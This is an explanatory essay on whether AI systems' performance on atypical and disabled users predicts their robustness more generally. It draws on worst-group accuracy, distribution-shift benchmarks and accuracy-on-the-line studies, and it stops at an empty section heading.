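# Does performance on atypical users predict how robust AI systems are in general?

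## The claim that atypical users are stress tests for AI

Most current AI systems learn from examples. Developers collect recordings, photographs, driving footage or text, and train a program called a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit these examples. An atypical user is a person whose speech, writing, images, behaviour or circumstances are rare in the examples. "User" here also includes people who encounter a system without using it, such as pedestrians in front of an automated car.

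Disability advocates and designers have argued for years that atypical users are stress tests. They expect a system that works for these users to handle unexpected situations, and one that fails them to fail other people later. If they are right, testing with atypical users gives developers a fairly easy way to learn how a system will behave in untested conditions.

### The wheelchair test

The best-known illustration comes from Jutta Treviranus, who founded and directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. In *We Count*, a talk to a World Wide Web Consortium workshop during the COVID-19 pandemic, she described an experiment she dated to 2015. She tested several machine-learning models that guide automated vehicles through intersections, using an unusual scene in which a friend propels her wheelchair backwards across the road, effectively but very erratically.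 Every model's output was to drive on, which would have run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back when the models were more mature and had learned from more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. When she returned, the newer models gave the same output "with greater confidence".

Her explanation is that the new data consisted of people in wheelchairs moving forwards. Laplace's rule of succession shows how such data could make a model more confident in a wrong prediction. If a model has met *n* wheelchair users and all of them moved the way they were facing, the rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will too. That is about 92% after ten examples and 99.9% after a thousand. A model using this estimate would predict that a woman rolling backwards into the road, facing the pavement she had just left, was about to leave the road. It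 would be wrong about her even though the estimate is a good one for wheelchair users in general. Driving models are far more complicated than this, but more data of this kind can affect them in the same way.

The story is an anecdote. Treviranus has named no models and given no figures, and the details vary between tellings. In This is HCD's *The Human Starburst* (2026), a podcast interview, she dated the test to 2013 and added that some developers had deliberately oversampled wheelchair data before the retest. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) described the friend as a man called Adam, who has cerebral palsy. She mentioned no test, only her expectation that machines would understand him no better than strangers do; well-meaning pedestrians grab his chair and push him back to the kerb. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias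 in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for an American disability rights organisation, called the story "anecdotal evidence" and described a different fault. In Moura's version, the system did not recognise the friend as a person at all, whereas in Treviranus's it failed to predict where she would go. These problems don't show that the test did not happen, but they do mean that nobody can rerun it.

Even if the story is accurate, it gives the claim only mixed support. An unusual pedestrian exposed a fault that ordinary footage had not, which is a reason to test on people like her. But when the developers added examples of the neglected group, as critics of biased data often recommend, the fault got worse. The added examples were presumably of typical wheelchair users, so the retest doesn't show what effect footage of people travelling backwards would have had. And because every model failed, the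 story doesn't show whether a model that passed would also have been safer in fog than the others.

A similar fault is much better documented in a fatal crash. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, far from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. The investigators said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The case did not involve disability, but the system did meet behaviour its designers had left out. The investigators also criticised a distracted operator, a weak safety culture and the decision to switch off the car's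 factory-fitted emergency braking.

The wheelchair story is hard to check against public data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) reported in *X-World* that people with disabilities were "entirely absent" from the large datasets in computer vision and robotics, so they added wheelchair and cane users to a driving simulator. Their models generally failed to detect canes "even with ample training data", which is consistent with Treviranus's view that more data alone does not solve the problem. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) found in *PMMA* that the widely used driving datasets still did not separate pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. They filmed their own dataset, with graduate students playing the users of wheelchairs, canes and walkers. Its nine categories distinguish a person pushing an empty wheelchair from a person pushing an occupied one, but none is for someone travelling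 backwards.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body. Wheelchairs can hide the legs, so detectors could plausibly have trouble detecting wheelchair users. This finding is more relevant to Moura's version of the story than to Treviranus's.

### From kerb cuts to stress testers

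Treviranus draws a much larger conclusion from her test. In the same talk she called people with disabilities "the stress testers of our systems" and the canaries in the coal mine for things that will go wrong. She described an early experiment that her centre calls the "lawnmower of justice". It cuts the top off the bell curve, so that a learning model gains no advantage from fitting the people in the middle and has to account for those at the edges. She reported that systems that give weight to the edge adapt to change, respond to the unexpected and "transfer to new contexts".

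She gave no measurements for this either. An earlier paper she co-wrote, *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), said that such learning models were "hypothesized" to cope better with changes of context. Its conclusion, however, stated without qualification that data from edge cases "will create a more inclusive and robust system".

The idea came to AI from inclusive design, which treats the people a product serves worst as its most valuable co-designers. In *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design*, Treviranus asks designers to work with people who cannot use the current design or struggle to. The usual example is the kerb cut, the small ramp that lets a wheelchair user get from the pavement to the street. Trewin and colleagues note that parents with prams and workers with heavy wheeled loads use it too. *Beyond the Spillover*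 (2026), a blog post, quotes B. Reid's definition of the "kerb-cut effect", in which technology that removes barriers for disabled people also benefits everyone else. The post also relays Reid's warning that if these wider benefits become the justification, designers may pursue only the improvements that have them and overlook disabled people's own needs. The blogger crystaljjlee disputes the usual history. Following the scholar Aimi Hamraie, she credits kerb cuts to disability activists who took sledgehammers to pavements at night, rather than to designers who discovered a side benefit by accident.

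The kerb cut is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. Ramps built for wheelchairs also help prams because prams have wheels and meet the same step. This shows that a change made for one group can help another group with the same problem. It gives no reason to think that a street with good ramps will also cope with unrelated problems, such as draining well in a storm.

A second source of the claim deals more directly with the unexpected. Engineers call rare situations "edge cases", often to justify postponing them. Trewin and colleagues trace a reply to Shaowen Bardzell, a researcher in human-computer interaction, who argued in 2010 that accommodating edge cases widens a design's audience and strengthens the design against unanticipated changes in users and uses. The book *Design for Real Life* proposed calling them "stress cases" instead, and *Methods of crisis* (2017) used that term to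 argue for designing with disabled people. *Design Is Tested at the Edges*, from the advocacy group Stimpunks, is the bluntest: "If your design only works for the average case, it doesn't work." Moura rejects the term "edge cases" for a different reason. He argues that treating disabled people as edge cases who do not merit equal consideration all but guarantees that the finished system will treat them unequally. That argument is about fairness, so it doesn't depend on whether disabled people's experience predicts anybody else's.

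### What "robust" means

Developers divide their examples into training data, which the model learns from, and test data, which they hold back to see how well it learned. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained their detectors on roughly 22,000 frames of video and tested them on about 5,000 others. They started with detectors already trained on COCO, a large general collection of photographs. Training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data is called fine-tuning.

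All of that video came from one parking lot on one day, so a detector could do well on the held-back frames and still fail on a snowy street at dusk. A difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use is called a distribution shift, and the new data are called out-of-distribution. In one mild kind, subpopulation shift, the groups of people stay the same and only their proportions change. Robustness is how well performance holds up under a specified set of distribution shifts, so a detector can be robust to snow and still fail to detect people in wheelchairs.

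One cause of poor robustness is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps predict the answer in the training data but has no real link to it, such as an indoor background for "cat". The belief that wheelchair users move forwards is instead a true generalisation with exceptions, so cleaning the data would not expose it as an error.

The choice of score matters as much. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all test cases, so large groups count most. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever measured group the system serves worst. Take two invented systems and 1,000 test cases, 950 from typical users and 50 from atypical ones:

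| | Typical users (950) | Atypical users (50) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% | 40% | 95.1% | 40% |
| System B | 96% | 80% | 95.2% | 80% |

A and B have nearly the same average. If both move to a clinic where half the users are atypical, which is a subpopulation shift, A's average falls to 69% but B's only to 88%.

Speech recognition has its own measure, the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Lower is better. If a speaker says ten words and the transcript has one wrong word, one missing word and one added word, the WER is 30%. The WER can exceed 100% if the transcript has enough added words.

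### Who counts as atypical

Atypical users differ from both attackers and random noise. An attacker looks for inputs that make a system fail, and tries again when one does not work, whereas Treviranus's friend is trying to cross the road. Random noise, such as the hiss of a microphone, has no lasting pattern, so its effects tend to cancel out over many recordings. Treviranus's friend travels backwards at every crossing, so a system that misjudges her will probably do so every time. Developers can mistake atypical users for noise in practice. Trewin and colleagues warn that data cleaning may delete outliers that are presumed to be measurement errors but are records of real people. Only experiments can show whether a system that withstands attackers or noise also copes with atypical users.

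People who are rare in a dataset may still be common in the world. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the World Health Organization's estimate that 1.3 billion people, about 16% of humanity, live with significant disability. It also stresses that disability arises from the interaction between a person and her surroundings. Whether someone is atypical similarly depends on the system she is using or encountering. A wheelchair user may be an unusual pedestrian for a self-driving car but a typical speaker for a dictation program. The paper also objects that AI projects often limit disabled people to supplying data or late feedback, with little say over what gets built. The same objection would apply to a company that recruited disabled people only as stress testers.

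Treviranus's own account of human needs is the most awkward evidence for the general claim. For decades she has asked people what they need to thrive, and she describes the answers as a "human starburst", in which about 80% of needs fall in the middle fifth of the space and the other 20% are scattered across the rest. In her account, the only data characteristic outliers share is their distance from the average, and they do not form a cluster.

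Suppose two people are equally far from the average person, at distance *r*, and differ from the average in unrelated ways, so that their directions are at right angles. The distance between them is √2 × *r*, or about 1.4*r*, so each is nearer to the average person than to the other. When people can differ in very many ways, most pairs of outliers picked at random are roughly like this. Success with a person who stutters is therefore no obvious reason to expect success with a person who rolls backwards, and anyone who claims otherwise needs to identify something that connects the two.

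It also complicates measurement, because a worst-group score covers only the groups someone has thought to define. Trewin and colleagues add that comparing groups requires enough people in each one, which may never be possible with scattered outliers.

### Four claims in one

The statement that atypical users are stress tests for AI combines at least four claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

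The detection claim, that testing on atypical users finds failures that testing on typical users misses, is the most modest. Suppose testers who stutter discover that a dictation program stops listening after two seconds of silence, even in the middle of a sentence, which fluent testers never noticed. The discovery is useful. But programs that wait longer may be no better in traffic noise, adding stuttered recordings to the training data may not help other speakers, and a badly set timer is little evidence of how the program will behave in new situations.

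According to the prediction claim, of two systems, the one that does better on atypical users will also do better under other distribution shifts. This could be true simply because that system is more capable overall. Suppose one of two programs that label photographs is larger and trained on more pictures, and so does better both on blurred photographs by blind people and on photographs taken at night. A buyer could then use the first score to forecast the second. The forecast would work even if sighted people's blurred pictures had already revealed every fault, training on blind people's pictures helped nobody else, and the labels gave no evidence about whether a system keeps to its developers' intentions.

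Another claim is that training on atypical users' data also improves performance for other people and conditions. Suppose a company adds recordings that people with Parkinson's disease made in their kitchens to its training data, and its speech recognition program gets better for everyone in noisy rooms. The kitchen noise in the recordings may have caused the improvement. The company could have learned about the noise problem from its ordinary tests, and the ranking of rival programs on Parkinson's speech might still not predict their ranking on anything else. Better transcripts also would not show whether an assistant built on the program follows its instructions.

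The alignment claim is more about a system's behaviour than its accuracy. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend, and the claim is that a system's treatment of atypical users shows whether its intended behaviour holds in new situations. Suppose a shopping assistant is instructed to ask before it spends money. A user with memory loss orders the same kettle four times and contradicts herself about the price, and the assistant asks her every time. The alignment claim would be true of this assistant if its behaviour here reliably predicted how it would act in other unplanned situations. The claim could be true even though the test found no failure, and even if the assistant misheard people in noise more often than its rivals did and the user's conversations were useless for training it to serve anyone else.

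The evidence on these claims comes from statistics and from experiments with speech recognition, image recognition and language models. Some of these experiments replace people with user simulators, which are language models told to play the user.

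## What a score on one group of users guarantees about others

One part of the prediction claim follows from arithmetic and needs no experiment. Suppose developers sort a system's users into *k* groups and measure its accuracy on each. Let *a*₁ be the accuracy on group 1 and *q*₁ the share of all cases that come from group 1, and so on for the other groups. The shares add up to 1, and

overall accuracy = *q*₁*a*₁ + *q*₂*a*₂ + … + *q*ₖ*a*ₖ

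Replacing every accuracy in this sum with the lowest one cannot raise the total, and because the shares add up to 1, the new total equals the lowest accuracy. Overall accuracy therefore never falls below worst-group accuracy, whatever the mix of users. No higher minimum holds for every mix, because overall accuracy equals worst-group accuracy when all users belong to the worst-served group.

Word error rate works the same way, except that the worst-served group's rate is an upper limit on the overall rate instead of a lower one. Each group is weighted by its share of the words spoken, so groups that talk more count for more.

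A model's accuracy on its worst group can be far below its average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most land birds over land. An ordinary image model told the two kinds of bird apart with 97.3% average accuracy, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A second model, which sorted the celebrity photographs in CelebA by hair colour, scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. The bird model will get at least 60% right on any new mix of the same four groups, but its 97.3% applies only to the mix in the training data.

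### Two models and an untested group

The table compares two invented models as the mix of majority and minority users changes. Model A is right for 95% of majority users and 60% of minority users, and model B is right for 93% and 75%. The last row adds a third group that nobody tested, on which A happens to score 80% and B 50%.

| Mix of users | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% majority, 10% minority | 91.5% | 91.2% |
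| 50% majority, 50% minority | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| 30% majority, 30% minority, 40% untested group | 78.5% | 70.4% |

If all users come from the two measured groups, B's overall score can never fall below 75%, while A's can fall to 60%. But A scores slightly higher than B until minority users make up about 12% of the total, after which B scores higher. A model is sure to score higher on every mix only if it scores higher in every group.

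When there are two groups, the change in overall accuracy is the change in the minority's share multiplied by the accuracy gap between the groups. Going from 10% to 50% minority users lowers A's accuracy by 40% of its 35-point gap, or 14 points, and B's by 40% of its 18-point gap, or about 7. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves the general version. The effect depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups differ, and whether the move is towards groups that the model serves badly. A model that is equally accurate for every group keeps the same overall accuracy when the proportions change, but that accuracy could still be as low as 60%.

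The last row matters most for the stress-test idea because B ends up behind A and below its supposed floor of 75%, despite doing better on the tested atypical users. This could not have been predicted from the first two scores. Advocates who call atypical users stress testers are mostly making a claim about untested groups and conditions, for which the arithmetic guarantees nothing. They would need evidence that scores on different groups tend to rise and fall together.

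### Who belongs to which group

Even for measured groups, the floor holds only if everyone belongs to exactly one group, the group labels are right, and the system does as well on each group in use as it did in the test. *ProME* (2026) states a typical version of the last condition, that group proportions may change at deployment while the distribution of cases within each group stays fixed.

Where that assumption holds, experimental results match the formula's predictions. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, tested models that return a list of possible labels and measured coverage, the share of cases in which the list contains the right one. When they reduced common pairings, such as waterbirds over water, from 95% to 50% of the evaluation data, coverage for the worst-served group moved by at most 3.7 percentage points.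 They note that they changed only the mix of groups and did not test changes to the cases within a group.

People often belong to several groups at once. Suppose a company tests a dictation program on 100 people with Parkinson's disease and 100 people with a strong regional accent, and ten people are in both sets. If the program understands everyone except those ten, it scores 90% on each group but 0% on the people who belong to both. A Parkinson's clinic in that region could find the program useless.

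One fix is to treat every combination of characteristics as a separate group, but the groups then become tiny. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a diabetes dataset with 5,000 patients for evaluation, of whom 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and only six are female, over 80 and Hispanic.

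A group's score is also an average over the people in it, so it can hide failures just as overall accuracy does. Suppose a test includes 100 wheelchair users, five of whom roll backwards. A system that correctly predicts the path of everyone except those five scores 95% on wheelchair users. When such a subset goes unrecognised, researchers in medical imaging call the problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

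*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) recounts a well-known example in which a model for reading chest X-rays was much worse at recognising pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in patients without a chest drain. The drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. Splitting the results by age and sex, which *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes as current standard practice, would not separate patients with drains from those without.

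Software can find some of these subsets without labels by clustering similar cases. In the experiments in *No Subclass Left Behind*, the score on the worst cluster was, on average, less than half as far from the true worst-subset score as overall accuracy was, though it still did not reveal the whole problem.

Some users, most clearly Treviranus's scattered outliers, fit no group. A score for them under a common label such as "other" would describe only the outliers who happened to be in the test. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) raises a related problem with benchmarks based on group labels. A good score on them guarantees robustness only against the few spurious correlations that the labels capture, and a model may start relying on others while it unlearns those. In a large collection of chest X-rays, for example, hospital tags and medical devices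 could correlate with the diagnosis, but nobody had labelled them.

Wrong labels distort the floor more directly. If a fifth of the people recorded as minority users are really majority users, model A's measured score on the minority is 67% but its true score is 60%, so a floor based on the measured score would be seven points too high. Labelling mistakes can also lower the score, as they did in Waterbirds. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, note that three species labelled as waterbirds are really land birds, which also puts their photographs in the wrong groups. Correcting the labels raised worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1% for models trained with group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group the model performs worst on.

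In simulations for *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), larger samples reduced random error but did not change the bias from uncertain group labels. For very small groups, though, random error is likely to be the bigger problem.

### When the minority group itself changes

The assumption that each group stays the same between testing and use is hardest to defend for atypical users. Developers usually have few examples of them, often from the people who were easiest to recruit. A company might test its dictation program on people with mild Parkinson's who can travel to its office, then sell it to people with Parkinson's whose speech the disease has affected far more.

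Jo and colleagues tested how much such a change matters. In CelebA, blond men are the rare group. For this group, the researchers used only images without glasses in training and only images with glasses in testing. They left the other groups unchanged. Worst-group accuracy with group DRO fell from 89.3% in the standard version of the task to 59.8% in the changed one. Another method, PDE, had the best worst-group accuracy in the standard version but fell from 91.0% to 56.3%. The researchers' own method, designed for this kind of shift, still fell from 90.4% to 72.1%.

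These comparisons involve separately trained models, so the drop is not exactly how much a single trained model's performance would fall if its users put on glasses. It is still a large drop from a change unrelated to hair colour.

Average accuracy barely changed despite the failure. For group DRO, it was 92.6% in the standard version and 92.4% in the changed one. Sagawa and colleagues counted 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images, or about 0.9%. By the mixture formula, a 30-point loss in 0.9% of cases lowers the average by only about a quarter of a point.

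How much a score falls depends on the shift. When Jo and colleagues changed the rare group in Waterbirds from waterfowl in training to seabirds in testing, group DRO still reached 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the standard version with corrected labels. In a task with coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the rare group's test images by 90 degrees. Group DRO lost about 7 points, while another method, DFR, fell from 59.8% to 28.0%.

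Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) have since repeated the glasses test on faces in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, with much the same result. Group DRO's accuracy was 59.2% on its worst group and 92.7% on average. They also built a text version, in which a model has to recognise toxic online comments. The rare group was toxic comments that mention Black people. In training, none of these comments also mentioned white people, and in the test all of them did. Group DRO scored 34.8% on its worst group and 87.8% on average. Shen and colleagues did not run the text task without the shift, so it is unclear how much the shift accounts for the low worst-group score.

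These results are discouraging for the claim that performance on atypical users predicts general robustness. A high score on blond men did not carry over even to other blond men, and the best method on the standard test was not the best on the changed one. A score on atypical users is evidence about people like those in the test, and the group's label may describe those people poorly.

### Too few cases

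The floor applies to a system's true accuracy on each group, which developers can only estimate. If a system gets a share *a* of *n* independent test cases right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). At 80% accuracy on 100 cases, it is 4 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Cutting the standard error to 1 percentage point would take 1,600 cases.

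Even this is optimistic if the cases are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) showed that when many test questions concern the same passage of text, the correct standard error can be more than three times the simple one. Recordings from the same speaker raise the same problem. Suppose a company collects ten recordings from each of ten people who stutter, and its program either always understands a person or never does. The 100 recordings then contain no more information about accuracy than one recording from each person would, and at 80% accuracy the standard error is almost 13 percentage points.

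The standard error formula is unreliable when there are very few cases. If a system gets 13 out of 13 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the system were certain never to fail. But a system that fails one user in five would get a perfect score on 13 users about 5% of the time. *Position* (2025) warns against using this kind of approximation for language models with fewer than a few hundred test cases, and few tests with disabled users have that many.

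Comparing two systems is somewhat easier if both are tested on the same cases, because some cases are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted. Suppose models A and B score 60% and 75% on the same 100 minority cases. If their results were unrelated, the standard error of the 15-point difference would be 6.5 points. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired comparisons reduces it to 4.6 points, and B is clearly ahead. With only 30 cases and the same correlation, the standard error would be 8.5 points, and a 15-point lead could be due to chance.

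The detection claim needs data from far fewer people than the prediction claim, which requires ranking the models. One person rolling backwards across a road is enough to show that a driving model can fail, and if every model fails in the same way, the problem is clear without a standard error.

Taking the lowest of many group scores adds a separate downward bias. If a system's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, with 100 cases per group, random error will push some measured scores up and others down, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. Octadion and colleagues give the average shift for four groups as about 1.03 standard errors, so the measured worst-group accuracy would be about 76%. With 20 groups it would be about 72%, and with 100 groups about 70%, even though true accuracy is still 80% on every group. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) approximates the shift for *G* groups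 as √(2 ln *G*) standard errors, but this gives 1.67 for four groups, which is too high.

Small groups make this worse. Octadion and colleagues simulated a procedure that was correctly designed to achieve 90% coverage in each of four groups. When it set its thresholds using only 13 cases from each of the two minority groups, the lowest coverage measured among the four groups averaged 84.2%. With 250 cases from each minority group, it averaged 88.0%.

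Because of this bias, a company that reports results for 100 groups will tend to look worse than an equally good rival that reports four, which gives both a reason to divide their users into fewer groups. The bias also means that a developer who retests the worst-scoring group on new people will usually see a better score, even if the system hasn't changed.

Measures of the gap between groups have a similar flaw. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common measures, such as the best group's score minus the worst group's, exaggerate true differences. In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%, but chance alone gives the measured scores a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. They correct for this by subtracting the variation expected from chance. They tested the correction on a model that predicts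 income from census data, where the smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set. Before the correction, how often the model recognised high earners differed clearly between age groups and between racial groups. Afterwards, they could no longer rule out that these differences were zero. Real disadvantages may still exist, because they could easily go unnoticed in groups this small.

Dropping small groups from the analysis would avoid the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalise the people in them. *Stylized Meta-Album* proposes averaging performance over the three worst groups instead of using only the worst one. The researchers used each measure to choose training settings for a bird-recognition task with 64 groups. The settings chosen with the three-group average led to a final worst-group accuracy of 94.2%, compared with 84.2% for those chosen with the single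 worst group. On a similar task with dogs, the choice of measure made almost no difference.

Another option is to estimate a group's score partly from other groups' data. *SureMap* (2024) explains that a separate average for each group has no systematic error but is unreliable when the group is small, while pooling the groups gives steadier estimates that lean towards the overall average. The regression approach tested on the diabetes patients is a version of this, and its developers report reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 people. Pooling works well if small groups resemble larger ones in ways the model captures. For people who are unlike everyone else in the data, it can produce a precise estimate that reflects other people's experience instead of theirs.

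## How scores on different groups and conditions move together across models

Performance on atypical users predicts general robustness only if the models that score best on one unusual group usually score best on other groups and conditions too. Testing this requires measurements on many models. Researchers usually summarise the results with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other set accounts for.

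### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for the claim comes from image recognition. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models that name the objects in photographs, all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Some of the 213 test conditions were synthetic, such as added noise or simulated snow, and others used new, unaltered photographs. Models did worse on a version of the ImageNet test set rebuilt from new pictures, but ordinary models' scores on the original predicted their scores on the new version almost exactly, with an R² of 1.00. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings, R² was 0.95.

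Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the work to more than 3,000 models and gave the pattern its name. They compared accuracy on held-back data of the same kind as the training data, called in-distribution accuracy, with accuracy on data that differed in some way:

| Training data | New test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | A newly collected version of the test set | 0.997 |
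| CIFAR-10 | The original test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on each model's worst region | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs from fixed cameras | Cameras in other places (models first trained on ImageNet) | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs from fixed cameras | Cameras in other places (models trained from scratch) | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

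The satellite result is the most encouraging for the prediction claim because it concerns a worst-served group. Across 162 models, accuracy on ordinary images predicted almost perfectly the accuracy in the region each model handled worst.

These figures use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The same gain in accuracy therefore raises the probit score more near 100% than near 50%.

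Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the lines appear. A model has to separate two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre in a space with *d* dimensions. The distribution shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the scatter around them by γ, and it also pushes the centres in a random direction. For models that divide the classes with a flat boundary, they prove that

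probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 84% accuracy falls to about 76% and one with 98% falls to about 92%. The random push hardly matters, because in a space with very many dimensions it almost never points in a direction that the model relies on.

Atypical users may break that assumption. Treviranus's friend rolls her wheelchair backwards, while a driving model may rely on wheelchair users rolling forwards. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear when an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. An atypical user isn't trying to fool the models, but her behaviour can contradict a learned pattern just as directly.

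A score on atypical users can predict robustness without adding anything to what ordinary accuracy already shows. If ordinary accuracy exactly determined both a speech recogniser's score on people who stutter and its score in traffic noise, the two scores would rank recognisers identically, so each would predict the other. But a buyer who already knew the recognisers' ordinary accuracy would learn nothing more about how they handle traffic noise by testing them on people who stutter. The test would add information only if recognisers that did better on stuttering than their ordinary accuracy predicted also tended to do better in noise than it predicted.

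Taori and colleagues call this surplus effective robustness, defined as a model's accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy the line predicts from its ordinary score. They illustrate the need for it with one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new data, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

Effective robustness in one condition mostly did not come with effective robustness in another. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions such as blur and fog, and −0.05 with robustness to deliberate attacks. Robustness to some individual corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across all corruptions did, but no corruption did so consistently.

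Models can exceed the accuracy predicted from their ordinary scores and still be less accurate than other models under difficult conditions. Models trained to resist attacks had, on average, 6.7 points of effective robustness to small changes between neighbouring video frames. But in a comparison of models with the same basic design, the attack-resistant ones were 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the ordinary ones. Their effective robustness did not make up for the ordinary accuracy they had lost.

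### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found that the relationship between scores failed much more badly on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. The test images came from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue, which is an ordinary kind of variation.

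Even when accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on new data are strongly correlated across models, the correlation can fail for large groups within the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models on each of several datasets. They then searched the new test data for subsets on which the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The search gives each test case a weight and adjusts the weights to lower the correlation, while keeping the subset at a chosen size.

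Across chest X-ray models, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy at a new hospital system, but −0.60 with accuracy on a subset containing about 77% of the new images. An invented example shows how both can be true. Model A is right for 80% of patients in the large subset and 60% of the others, while model B is right for 78% and 80%. B wins overall, by about 78% to 75%, although it is less accurate on the subset with more than three quarters of the patients. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another.

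A search for negative correlations tends to find them, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subsets on models not used in the search. They also compared them with random subsets, where the correlation stayed strongly positive, and with the cases that models most often got wrong, where it was weak. The subsets therefore seem to reflect something real about the models, but they are harder to recognise by looking at the cases in them. One group of lung-lining abnormalities appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all the new ones, a difference that a doctor choosing a test group would be unlikely to notice. Subsets with a clearly negative correlation could include about half of a collection of online comments sorted by the demographic groups they mention, but only 6% of a set of sketches.

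Researchers' choice of test data may have made straight-line relationships between scores look more universal than they are. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular robustness tests don't change spurious correlations in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes such a model, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most leading datasets in their audit showed the line, and they take this as a sign that those datasets are unsuitable for detecting reliance on spurious correlations.

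Comparing the worst-served groups across datasets is closer to what advocates of stress testing have in mind. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares how training methods rank by worst-group accuracy on different image datasets. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA correlated only mildly. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ correlated negatively, so methods that did better for the worst group on one tended to do worse on the other. Choosing a method by its Waterbirds score could therefore give worse results on NICO++ than choosing at random.

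Pooling very different models can also hide a change in the direction of a correlation. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) measures how well 56 image models detect that an input is unlike their training data, which is a different skill from classifying that input correctly. Among models with an ordinary accuracy of up to about 76%, the more accurate ones tended to be better at detection, with a rank correlation (which compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores) of 0.38. Above 76%, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Most of the models in the lower range had been trained to resist attacks, so the positive correlation there may reflect that training more than accuracy in general. Accuracy was almost no guide to detection in the upper range, which is the relevant one for anyone choosing between good models.

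### The curve between majority and minority accuracy

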